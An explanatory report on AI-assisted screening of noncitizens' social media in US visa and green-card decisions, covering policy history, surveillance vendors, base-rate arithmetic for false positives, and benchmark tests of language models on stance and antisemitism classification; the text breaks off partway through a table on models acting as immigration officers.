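# Error rates, contestability and due process in AI screening of immigration decisions

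## How governments screen what noncitizens say

Speech screening means searching a person's posts, writings, protests or associations for grounds to refuse or withdraw an immigration status. The best-known case is "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other US-designated terrorist groups. Axios revealed it on March 6, 2025, in *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, citing unnamed senior department officials. They described AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for terrorist sympathies expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Officials were also checking lawsuits by Jewish students and news reports of demonstrations for the names of foreigners. One official said a post that seemed to endorse the attack could be grounds for revocation.

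Later that month Secretary of State Marco Rubio put the number of revoked visas at 300 or more, according to a Brookings Institution report quoted in *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). Later totals are far larger, but they cover every reason for revocation and don't show how many people lost a visa over something they said. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an archive of policy changes, records a State Department count of over 100,000 by January 2026, including 8,000 student visas. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reported a count of 175,000 in August, when the department attributed most revocations to criminal activity. Ten weeks later the count had passed 300,000, according to *Trump Administration Drops the Hammer on Visa Violators, Revokes More Than 300,000* (Clark, 2026).

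In October 2025 the department itself posted examples of such cases, from a group of six foreigners whose visas it had revoked over remarks about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The posts appear in the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the United Auto Workers (UAW) and two other unions filed in a lawsuit to end the screening. The complaint presents one side's case, though much of it rests on cables, contracts and sworn testimony.

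### Visas, green cards and removal

A noncitizen is anyone who is not a citizen of the country concerned, whether a visitor, a student or a permanent resident. A visa lets its holder seek entry to the United States for a stated purpose. Official documents refer to visas by class, such as F for academic students, M for vocational students, J for exchange visitors and H-1B for skilled workers. Foreign students also depend on a SEVIS record, a federal database entry that shows whether they are in lawful status. Permanent residents, who hold a "green card", may live and work in the country indefinitely.

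Visa revocation cancels a visa already issued and can make a holder who is in the country liable to removal, the legal term for deportation. Consular officers may usually revoke a visa only when the holder is ineligible for it, but the State Department's manual also allows a "prudential revocation" when the department merely suspects ineligibility. Permanent residents have no such visa to revoke, and in 2025 the government instead used the foreign-policy ground against several of them. This ground makes a noncitizen deportable when the Secretary of State finds that their presence could seriously harm American foreign policy.

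### From an account to a decision

A case starts with a name or a social media account. Applicants supply many of the accounts themselves. Since 2019 they have had to list every one they used in the previous five years, as EFF, a digital-rights group critical of the screening, notes. In February 2026 the Office of Management and Budget approved a similar requirement on forms for people already in the country. It expects about 3.5 million respondents, including some citizens sponsoring a relative. Names can also come from universities, protest coverage or lawsuits.

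Someone must then match the account to the right person. Most of this work is already done if an applicant has listed a handle. If screening starts with only a name in a news story, an analyst or a search tool has to find the account, and a wrong match puts a stranger's posts in the person's file.

The next step is to classify each post by judging whether it supports terrorism, shows hostility to the country or does neither. Software can sort posts by keyword or estimated sentiment, or an analyst can read them, but either can miss a joke. EFF recounts that in 2012 border agents turned back an Irish citizen who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which was slang for partying.

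Human review differs by route. In the student protest cases, analysts at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote a report of analysis on each person and referred some of them to the State Department, where officials sometimes searched further. At consulates, the March 2025 rules required officers to send certain student applicants to a fraud prevention unit for the social media check. After this review, a consular officer can refuse a visa, the State Department can revoke one, the Secretary of State can make a foreign-policy finding, or an immigration officer can deny a green card. After a revocation or a finding, the State Department informs DHS, which can arrest the person and begin removal proceedings.

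Notice means telling people that the government has made or will make a decision about them, and on what grounds. Without notice, they can hardly respond. Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn the basis of a decision, respond to it and have it corrected, and it depends heavily on where the person is. In removal proceedings, DHS has to prove its charge before an immigration judge. A visa applicant abroad can do much less to contest a consular officer's refusal, because American courts generally do not review it.

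### The orders, the cables and the widening circle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14161 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. It directed agencies to vet noncitizens, including those already in the country, "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to ensure that these people do not "bear hostile attitudes" toward American citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles, a criterion much broader than terrorism. Under a closing clause that is standard in such orders, the order creates no enforceable rights.

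Nine days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14188, *Additional Measures to Combat Anti-Semitism*. He ordered agencies to use all legal tools, including removal, against the perpetrators of "unlawful anti-Semitic harassment and violence". He also asked for recommendations on how universities might monitor foreign students and staff and report activities that could bar them from the country on security grounds. The order is about unlawful conduct, but in the accompanying fact sheet, the White House promised to cancel the student visas of all "Hamas sympathizers" on campuses.

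The State Department turned the orders into instructions by cable. A cable of February 28, 2025, had "Catch and Revoke" in its title. On March 25, Rubio ordered a mandatory social media check for three groups of F, M and J applicants: anyone an officer had reason to believe had openly advocated for a designated terrorist organization, anyone who had been in the United States on such a visa between October 7, 2023, and August 31, 2024, and anyone whose SEVIS record the government had terminated since October 7, 2023. Officers needed no suspicion to check the second group, whose members had been in the country during the year of the Gaza protests. The same cable let officers revoke the visas of people already in the United States if new information came up.

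In May the department paused student visa interviews and tried a fuller check on everyone applying to travel to Harvard, including visiting speakers. Officers were to ask applicants to make their accounts public and to consider whether a private account, or no online presence, was a sign of "evasiveness". On June 18 the department extended the check to all F, M and J applicants. According to the UAW's account of the internal cable, Rubio encouraged officers to consider refusing people whose posts showed "political activism", even where no statutory bar applied.

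The review expanded to H-1B workers in December 2025, and later to fiancés, religious workers, domestic staff of diplomats, and victims of trafficking and other crimes. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) adds foreign journalists and Canadian and Mexican professionals from October 1, 2026. In August, a conservative news outlet had described the plan from an internal memo. The department shared the article on its official X account but declined to confirm the specifics, according to *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026). The September notice did not explain how officers would evaluate posts or which ones could affect a decision, as IANS's *US expands social media checks for visas* (2026) pointed out.

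The screening criteria have also widened. Sledge (2026), in *Rubio Is Trying to Keep Leftists Out of U.S*, described a new State Department visa policy on "far-left terrorism" that covers supporters of "economic sabotage" and could reach activists who call for boycotts of Israel.

### Green cards and "anti-American" views

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides on green cards, work permits and naturalization, began counting antisemitic activity on social media against applicants in April 2025. Its *Clarifying Discretionary Factors in Certain Immigration Benefit Requests* (2025), issued on August 19, applies to benefits that an officer may refuse even to someone who meets all the formal requirements. It treats endorsing or promoting the views of an anti-American or terrorist organization, including antisemitic ideologies, as an "overwhelmingly negative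 factor." The agency pointed to a section of immigration law from 1952 for the meaning of "anti-American." That section bars communists and advocates of overthrowing the government from becoming citizens. In a news release also dated August 19, USCIS (2025) said it was adding a search for anti-American activity to its social media vetting.

Officers received more concrete guidance in March 2026, in training materials that the New York Times obtained and Isaac (2026) summarized in *Antisemites need not apply, US says of aliens seeking green cards*. According to the UAW's account of the Times report, examples of conduct that should weigh against a green card include a post reading "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" and a map with Israel's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine". The materials direct officers to pay particular attention to people who took part in campus activity after the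 October 2023 attack.

On May 22, 2026, USCIS told officers in a memo that any adverse factor may weigh against granting a green card inside the country, according to Columbia University's *USCIS Issues Policy Memo and Press Announcement on Adjustment of Status* (2026). The applicant may then have to apply through a consulate abroad. For a person with a disputed post on file, the decision would then be made where a refusal is hardest to challenge.

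### What is known about the software

The firmest evidence comes from federal spending records and agency documents that the UAW cites, which show that both departments have, or recently had, licenses for tools that search and analyze social media.

| Product | Purchases on record | Reported function |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State, $48,500, 2025; Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), $90,354, 2025 | Searches social networks, chat rooms and forums |
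| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE, $4.2 million, 2023 | Finds a person's accounts from biographical details, tracks "sentiment and emotion", rates risk |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | State, from 2021, with an option to September 2026 | Keeps looking for new material on a person after the first search |
| Skopenow | State, $513,251, 2021 | Compiles a report on one person's posts and images |
| Dataminr | State, $2.8 million, 2025 | Searches and analyzes public posts and news |
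| Tangles (Penlink) | ICE, $2.3 million, 2025 | Matches faces, analyzes the sentiment of posts, follows chosen accounts |

DHS also lists Babel, Dataminr and a similar product, NexusXplore, in its inventory of AI uses. But a license shows only that an agency could use a tool. Several of these contracts predate Catch and Revoke by years, and descriptions of what the products can do come largely from the companies selling them.

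Evidence that officials have used such tools on students' speech is thinner. It comes mainly from unnamed officials who spoke to Axios and from an April 2025 NBC News report that a DHS task force was using analytical tools to search the social media histories of some 1.5 million foreign students. The unions allege that AI drives the whole program, but they cannot say which technologies the government is using and refer only to "these or other similar" ones.

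The scale of the announced vetting gives their inference some support. In August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting", including of their social media, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Checking each person once by hand, at ten minutes a person, would take about 4,600 full-time staff a year. Either software does most of the checking or most visa holders' posts go unread. USCIS reported 12,502 social media checks in fiscal year 2025, about 50 per working day, which staff could easily do by hand.

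Nobody outside the government knows which product flags whom, what score or keyword triggers a flag, how often flags are wrong, or whether an officer reads the original post before acting. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a keyword search to a language model that drafts the finding. When asked on March 28, 2025, Rubio declined to say how officials identify people, because "we're looking for more people".

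### Why the government says it screens

The administration defends this screening mainly on security grounds. The State Department calls every visa decision a national security decision and a visa a privilege rather than an entitlement. A senior official told Axios that it "would be negligent" to ignore publicly available information when AI tools can search it. Trump's antisemitism order adds a second justification, the protection of Jewish students, who according to the order had faced harassment, threats and assault on campus since October 2023.

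Officials also said their predecessors had neglected the job. They had examined 100,000 people in the student database and found no visa revoked under President Biden over an arrest or a suspension from school. This finding supports following up on arrests and suspensions but does little to justify reading posts. Abed Ayoub, head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, told the outlet that the government was "policing speech and using faulty technology", and traced the idea to Operation Boulder, the Nixon administration's surveillance of pro-Palestinian groups in 1972.

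### What counts as an error

Whether the technology is faulty is partly a question of measurement. A flag is a result, from software or an analyst, that marks a person for further attention. A false positive is a flagged person who does not meet the standard screeners are supposed to apply. The base rate is the share of everyone screened who does meet it. Two other measures are easy to confuse because both depend on how many people are wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not meet the standard. Precision is the share of flagged people who do meet the standard, which is what an officer reviewing a flagged file needs to know.

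All of these measures assume a standard that two careful reviewers would apply in the same way. Anyone would call the Irish tourist a false positive, since he planned no harm. Flagging the person who wrote "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" is correct under the USCIS training materials, but in EFF's view of the First Amendment, the government is punishing that person for protected speech. More accurate software would have helped the tourist, but it would only identify the second person more reliably.

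## Why accurate screening can still flag mostly innocent people

Software that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if very few people meet the standard, even when the standard is clear. The share of flagged people who meet the standard, called precision, depends on the base rate, the false positive rate and the detection rate. The detection rate is the share of people meeting the standard whom the screening flags.

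The formula comes from counting correct and false flags separately. The base rate times the detection rate gives the share of the whole population that the software flags correctly. The share of people who do not meet the standard, times the false positive rate, gives the share it flags wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

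In a hypothetical example, software screens 1,200,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000, or 120, meet the standard. With a 90% detection rate, it finds 108 of the 120. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it adds about 12,000 false flags, and its precision, the share of flagged people who meet the standard, is about 0.9%. A vendor could truthfully call this software 99% accurate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,200 false flags and raises precision to about 8%, so more than nine in ten flagged people would still be innocent.

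*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the same relationship in terms of odds. The paper studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit violence if released before trial. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds that a person meets the standard by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is right. In the example the ratio is 90, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 111. For a flag to be right half the time, the ratio would have to be 9,999. At the same detection rate, that means one false flag for about every 11,000 innocent people.

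Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools have ratios between about 2 and 6, but a ratio of 32 is needed even at a 3% base rate. The bound applies to human judgment as much as to software. Rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies doesn't help, because it doesn't change how people are ranked.

### More posts, more chances for a false match

The 1% in the example is a rate per person, but software often scores individual posts. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless post in 10,000. Someone with 2,000 harmless posts would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. Keeping that person's risk at 1% would require an error rate of about one post in 200,000.

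A system that requires several matches before flagging anyone can still flag many innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15 indicators, it would flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocents, even though the chance of an innocent person matching 15 specific indicators chosen in advance is practically zero. Under the same assumptions, doubling the indicators to 2,000 while keeping the threshold at 15 would raise the number to about 83,000. Collecting more data on each person can therefore make flags less reliable unless the threshold rises too.

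False flags also fall more heavily on some groups than others. In a numerical example in the 2026 paper, two groups have the same rate of violence, but harmless people in one group have more recorded risk markers because police watch them more closely. Precision is 64% in the less policed group and 11% in the other. Similarly, a student who posts about politics every day is more likely to be falsely flagged than one who rarely posts.

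### Studies of screening for rare threats

Researchers studied this problem in national security screening long before the current visa checks. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed lie detector tests for employees of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It gives the example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, who take a test more accurate than any real polygraph. If the threshold were set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail.

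The base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or threshold. The committee calculated results for a somewhat weaker test, set to catch half of all liars. If half of the people tested were lying, 81% of those flagged would be liars, but if only one in 1,000 were lying, the figure would fall to 0.4%. Good results in criminal investigations are therefore poor evidence that a tool will work for mass screening.

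*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) makes a similar calculation for iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to detect lying travelers from their facial movements. According to the developers' figures, the system caught about 74% of liars and wrongly flagged about 24% of truthful people. If 5% of travelers lied, 13.7% of its flags would be correct. If one in 10,000 lied, 0.03% would be correct. These results are probably generous, since the developers tested the system on only nine pairs of unfamiliar actors, and individual scores ranged from 10% to 100%.

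All such results depend on an assumed base rate, and some assumptions are extreme. A literature review by Munk (2017) is titled *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*. The software in the worked example would reach that ratio only if about one person in nine million met the standard. That rate might fit people plotting an attack, but people who praise one online are surely more common.

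There are other arguments against automated searches for terrorists besides the arithmetic. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) called automated identification "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Its reasons included the poor quality of linked data and terrorists' efforts to hide.

### The reply that a flag is only a lead

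Defenders of screening answer that no sensible agency would punish everyone the software flags. Taipale (2007) made this case to the Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. The testimony was a reply to Jonas and Harper, who had argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that searching data for unknown terrorists would waste money and infringe civil liberties.

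In testimony, Taipale conceded that even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false positives when the target is extremely rare, but said that real systems work in stages. Analysts start with a group in which targets are more common than in the general population, and only people flagged at one stage go on to the next. Analysts can then use links between known suspects to find some of the people earlier stages missed. Taipale cited early research on model systems in support and acknowledged that real systems still needed study.

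The worked example supports this reply. Suppose a human reviewer checks its roughly 12,100 flags, keeps 90% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 97 true and 1,200 false flags remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to about 7.5%. If the agency had also started with a group in which one person in 1,000 met the standard, precision would reach about 45%.

Suppose a reviewer who defers to the software also keeps 90% of the true flags but rejects only 10% of the false ones. About 97 true and 10,800 false flags remain, so precision is still 0.9%, and the review has lost 11 true cases. Experiments would have to show how closely real reviewers resemble either of these two, but whether they can improve on the software depends partly on what they see. Someone who reads the same isolated post in the same poor translation may well repeat the software's mistake. Asking the person who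 wrote the post what it meant could provide new evidence.

Taipale made this argument on the condition that a match should prompt further investigation, not automatically trigger serious consequences. The National Research Council took the same view of failed polygraph tests. It noted that doctors can use imperfect screening tests when a more accurate follow-up test exists, but no such test existed for the polygraph. Similarly, calling a flag a lead is reassuring only if the follow-up can tell true flags from false ones.

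### What each mistake costs

Missed threats can do far more harm than false flags, which can justify a threshold that produces many false flags. The polygraph committee also considered a stricter threshold for the 10,000 employees, which would wrongly fail only 39 but catch just 2 of the 10 spies. The table compares the total harm from false flags and missed spies under each threshold and with no screening, counting each false flag as one unit of harm.

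| Harm from one missed spy | No screening | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | 119 | 1,618 |
| 100 units | 1,000 | 839 | 1,798 |
| 1,000 units | 10,000 | 8,039 | 3,598 |

If missing a spy does only 10 times as much harm as wrongly flagging an employee, not screening does the least harm. At 100 times, the strict threshold does the least harm, and at 1,000 times, the loose one does. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches six more spies but wrongly flags 1,559 more employees, so it is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least 260 times as bad as a false flag. The table leaves out the cost of testing and any deterrent effect.

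The harm of a false flag depends on what officials do with it. When a bank's software wrongly suspects card fraud, the customer gets a phone call, as Schneier pointed out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*. A false flag also does little harm if a visa officer only spends ten minutes reading a file, but it does far more if it leads to arrest and removal. The harm of a missed case varies just as much. It could be enormous if the person is planning an attack, but it is hard to see what comparable harm follows from missing someone who would only have posted another slogan. The security argument can therefore support a loose threshold for deciding which files to read, but revoking a visa calls for a much stricter one.

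No calculation can settle what the ratio should be. The National Research Council declined to recommend a formal cost-benefit analysis because it saw no scientific basis for measuring things like staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same scale. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) likewise treats the acceptable risk of error as an ethical decision.

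The public may accept many false flags. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick et al., 2025), a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland, estimated that respondents would tolerate about 26 false alarms among 200 air passengers. But in the survey's scenario, officers correctly identified every innocent passenger, and only about 2% of respondents said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. People may tolerate more errors when they expect others to suffer them.

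### Wrong person, wrong reading, wrong consequence

The calculations so far do not distinguish between types of error. A case in speech screening can go wrong in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

An agency has the wrong person when it attributes a stranger's account to someone, perhaps because they share a name. The person can often disprove this factual mistake if anyone tells them about it. A wrong reading occurs when the account is theirs but the software or an officer misunderstands a post. The Irish tourist's joke is one example, and a quotation that someone shared to condemn it could be another. Correcting a wrong reading takes context, which the person who posted it is often best placed to supply.

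The legal consequence can be wrong even when the right person has been identified and their views have been correctly understood. An officer might correctly understand that a student supports a boycott but wrongly treat this as support for terrorism under the law. Correcting that error requires a legal argument and someone with the authority to accept it.

Testing a classifier on labeled posts measures only how often it misreads them. A product could score 95% on such a test and still attribute many posts to the wrong people. If officials got the identity, the meaning of the posts and the law each right in 95% of files, and the mistakes were independent, about 14% of files would contain at least one error.

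### When nobody can measure the error rate

Measuring any of these errors requires a right answer to compare with the decision, and a vague standard may not supply one. Suppose 5,000 of the 12,000 people wrongly flagged in the worked example had harshly criticized American policy. If the standard is support for terrorism, precision is 0.9%. If the standard also covers a "hostile attitude", and harsh criticism counts as one, precision rises to about 42%, even though the same software flagged the same people.

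Whether a post is hostile to the country's founding principles depends on where officials draw the line. Discussions of surveillance often overlook this problem. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, a blog post from a university center for technology policy, assumes that every intercepted message is either criminal or innocent, which is reasonable for a message about a bomb plot. Technology experts objected to an earlier ICE plan for automated vetting in a letter quoted by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warning that algorithms designed to predict "undefined qualities" could flag immigrants arbitrarily while appearing objective. Even in polygraph screening for spies, the National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

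Even with a clear standard, an agency cannot measure errors if nobody checks the outcomes. When a consulate refuses a visa, officials never learn whether the applicant would have done any harm in the United States. They also rarely investigate people the software did not flag, so they cannot count the cases it missed. Wernick and colleagues note that researchers can determine missed cases only in a controlled test where they already know the correct answers. An agency may record how many flags its officers uphold, but this measures agreement between officers and software, and both can be wrong.

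Secrecy makes outside evaluation even harder. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Harper (2007) told the Senate that it was hard to tell which security programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. In 2008, the National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the government's automated searches for terrorists, and recommended evaluating them before deployment and periodically afterward.

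An agency could estimate a minimum error rate, even without knowing the correct decisions, by having two reviewers judge the same files independently. If the standard is clear, at least one reviewer must be wrong whenever they disagree. Disagreement on 20% of files would therefore mean an average error rate of at least 10% across the two reviewers. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both reviewers can make the same mistake.

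## Tests of software and human reviewers

A consulate rarely learns whether a refusal was right, but researchers can test a program on posts that people have labeled and count how often it gives the same label. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 used material similar to what visa screeners read, such as posts about the war in Gaza and reports of antisemitism on American campuses.

The papers report precision and recall (another name for the detection rate). Many combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum and runs from 0 to 1. A program that catches every case but whose flags are usually wrong gets a low F1. If a test has several categories, the score is an average across them.

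Most of the models in these tests were old by the end of 2026, and newer ones might do better, but agencies don't always run the newest software. The State Department's contract for Babel X dates from 2021, though the vendor may have updated the product since.

### Which side a post is on

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) had one labeler familiar with the conflict sort 1,057 Reddit comments into pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian and undefined. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with the labeler on 87% of them, with an F1 score of 0.88. Running GPT-4o mini on millions of comments would have cost too much, so Oded used its labels to train a cheaper classifier, which scored 0.79. The classifier labeled 40 of the 309 pro-Israel comments (12.9%) as pro-Palestinian and 30 of the 462 pro-Palestinian comments (6.5%) as pro-Israel.

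At that rate, someone who wrote five pro-Israel comments would have an even chance of having at least one counted as pro-Palestinian, if the errors were independent. Oded could correct for these errors statistically when comparing large groups among 2.7 million comments, but the correction doesn't work on one person's file. Oded calls the classifier unfit for judging individuals.

Scores were higher in a research contest described in *StanceNakba Shared Task* (Aldous, Biswas and colleagues, 2026). Teams classified English posts from X as pro-Palestine, pro-Israel or neutral, and the winner reached an F1 of 0.96. But the organizers labeled each post according to the search that found it. They labeled posts found by searching for "I stand with Palestine" or "I stand with Gaza" pro-Palestine, did the same for Israel, and labeled the results of a general search on the conflict neutral. They deleted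 the stance phrases before the test, but a post that quoted "I stand with Israel" to mock it would still have been labeled pro-Israel, and a program that classified it correctly would have been marked wrong.

The Arabic half of the contest had better labels. Two people labeled each of its 1,205 posts, which were about normalization with Israel and refugees in Jordan, and a third settled disagreements. The best score there was 0.87. Several teams had trouble recognizing posts that took neither side, which is a serious weakness in a screening tool because most posts take neither side. The classifier put 69% of Oded's 2.7 million comments in the undefined group.

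### Antisemitism and support for terrorism

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets from 2019 to 2023. Human labelers had judged 17% antisemitic under the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which the State Department also uses. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B performed best, with a prompt that guided it through the steps a human labeler would take. The researchers ran it 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer.

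On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, this model had a precision of 68% and a recall of 78%, meaning that about one in three of its flags was wrong and it missed more than one in five antisemitic tweets. It also flagged 8% of the tweets that were not antisemitic. If only one tweet in 100 were antisemitic, the same error rates would lower its precision to about 9%.

Extreme material is probably rarer than that in most people's posts. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found that about 1 in 2,000 documents were extremist in a sample of the text that developers use to train language models. This is a lower bound because the method misses some extremist documents. Extremist documents differ from antisemitic tweets, but at a base rate of 1 in 2,000, the Llama model's error rates would give a precision of about 0.5%.

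In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly 9,000 descriptions of antisemitic incidents from two advocacy groups' databases. The model recognized between 91% and 98% of them, depending on the database and the prompt, and wrongly flagged none of the invented news stories about events such as Passover seders and Jewish folk dance classes. The study then used student newspapers as a more realistic test.

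The researchers then tested GPT-4o on 224 real articles that mentioned Jews, Israel, Palestine or Gaza. Experts found that 19 of them described an antisemitic incident. GPT-4o's precision was 27% and its recall 53%, which works out at 10 correct flags and 27 false ones.

One of the labels in this study, "condoning terrorism", is close to the standard that officials announced for Catch and Revoke. GPT-4o's F1 for that label was 0.81 on the campus incident database and 0.08 on the newspapers. It found three of the five relevant newspaper articles but wrongly applied the label to about 70 others, for a precision of 4%. Five articles are too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop is easy to explain, because every entry in the database was an antisemitic incident, while the newspapers had many articles about Israel and Gaza that did not condone terrorism.

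| Test | Material | Source of the labels | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oded | 1,057 Reddit comments | One person | 87% correct, F1 0.88 |
| Aldous and colleagues | 211 English posts | Search phrase | F1 0.96 |
| Aldous and colleagues | 181 Arabic posts | Two people, third to settle | F1 0.87 |
| Patel and colleagues | 6,941 English tweets | Trained labelers | Precision 68%, recall 78% |
| Halevy and colleagues | 224 English news articles | Experts, by consensus | Precision 27%, recall 53% |

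Halevy and colleagues also left out incidents whose only labels concerned Israel, such as boycott activity, because the leading definitions of antisemitism differ on whether they count. The USCIS training materials cover this kind of speech, so the test omits the cases that are hardest for officers.

### Jokes, quotations and slogans

Patel and colleagues examined 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Offensive tone or stereotypes accounted for 28% of them, quotations and news reports for 25%, opinions for 21% and sarcasm for 6%. Most of the tweets wrongly flagged as antisemitic were in the first group, including one that said weapons made in Israel "are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing". The labelers had decided that this tweet criticized a state's actions without using an antisemitic trope. The models also flagged a tweet that mocked the conspiracy theory that George Soros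 controls all Jews.

The models also made cruder mistakes. When a baseball fan tweeted about missing a bobblehead giveaway for the Dodgers player Kiké Hernández, they took the player's first name for a slur. Another person had typed a "k" instead of an "l" in "likes". A human reviewer would recognize either mistake in seconds, but only by reading the tweet.

People who quote or reuse hateful language run a similar risk. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) cites audits in which moderation systems flagged too many posts that argued against hate or reclaimed a slur. Its own experiment used sentences that were identical except for the group they were about. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Political slogans pose a harder problem because more training data will not settle disputes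 over their meaning. People who chant "from the river to the sea" disagree with their critics, and sometimes with each other, about what it means.

Context would help with many of these errors. Oded's classifier processed each comment without the surrounding thread. The people who labeled the tweets could open links, pictures and replies, while the models had only the text.

### Arabic dialects and machine translation

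Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing, but they often post in regional dialects with their own vocabulary. For *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had teams write 24,051 harmful and harmless texts in standard Arabic and five dialects. The best program, a classifier trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, separated harmful from harmless texts with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.94. Four small general-purpose language models had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.74.

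The best classifier's F1 was 0.85 on Moroccan texts and 0.97 on Palestinian ones. However, all 400 harmless Palestinian examples in the dataset are in the adult content category. None are about violence, harassment or hatred, so the Palestinian score can't show whether the classifier would wrongly flag an innocent post about Gaza.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) instead used 6,731 real YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, which three native speakers of each dialect labeled for sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer OpenAI model than the others described here, flagged too many comments that gave religious advice about modest dress or debated the roles of men and women. It still did so, but less often, when the prompt included the labelers' definition of sexism. Smaller classifiers trained on the comments missed sexism that was only implied.

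A program that mistakes religious advice for hostility could misread a devout applicant's posts in the same way, even though visa officers aren't looking for sexism. The two Arabic tests don't support a general ranking of dialects, because Egyptian was among the easiest in the first and the hardest in the second.

Translation can introduce an error before anyone starts to classify. According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, police in the West Bank arrested a Palestinian construction worker in 2017 after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but a reviewer who could read the original could have caught the mistake even at the time.

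### People disagree about the labels

No test can show that a program is more accurate than the labels used to test it. Researchers often measure agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the labelers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the Arabic posts in the stance contest, kappa was 0.84. With three equally common labels, that means two people disagreed on about one post in nine. The winning program's score of 0.87 was therefore not far below the rate at which people agreed.

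Agreement was similar in the Arabic dialect test, although the labelers worked with texts their own teams had written. Kappa was 0.88 for harmful versus harmless, 0.84 for hate speech and 0.72 for harassment, and about 11% of the texts needed discussion. Oded had only one labeler, so the 87% accuracy measures only agreement with one person's reading.

It also matters who labels the comments. In a first trial, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited people who lived in the right country, regardless of where they were born, and some of the labels diverged sharply from the rest. They then required labelers to have been born in the country and to hold its nationality as well. Even then, the models made more mistakes on comments the native speakers disagreed on. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because if two of three people call a comment sexist, a program that agrees with the third is counted as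 wrong.

Some of the official answers are debatable. In the antisemitism test, one tweet said that France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist "for supporting her people's cause" and exposing Israel's crimes. The labelers had marked it antisemitic, but all eight models classified it as not antisemitic, so the test recorded eight errors. The labelers may have seen something in the tweet's link that was not in the text. Patel and colleagues agreed that some of the tweets the models missed could not be judged from the words alone.

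Results also vary between programs. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which language models often classified the same text very differently. An applicant's result could therefore depend on which product the agency bought.

### Language models as immigration officers

A model could also assess a whole application. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and an April 2024 version of GPT-4, both now long out of date. They used the design of Hainmueller and Hopkins's 2015 survey experiment, in which participants played US immigration officials and chose between two invented applicants. Each profile combined nine attributes, such as gender, education, country of origin, job plans and earlier trips to the United States. The models chose between applicants in 10,000 random pairs.

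Mao and Zhao then estimated how much weight each attribute carried. In their model, if one applicant's weights add up to *d* more than the other's, the chance of choosing that applicant is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d). The table applies their estimates to pairs of applicants who differ in only one respect.

| Chance of choosing | Survey participants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman over a man | 53% | 58% | 63% |
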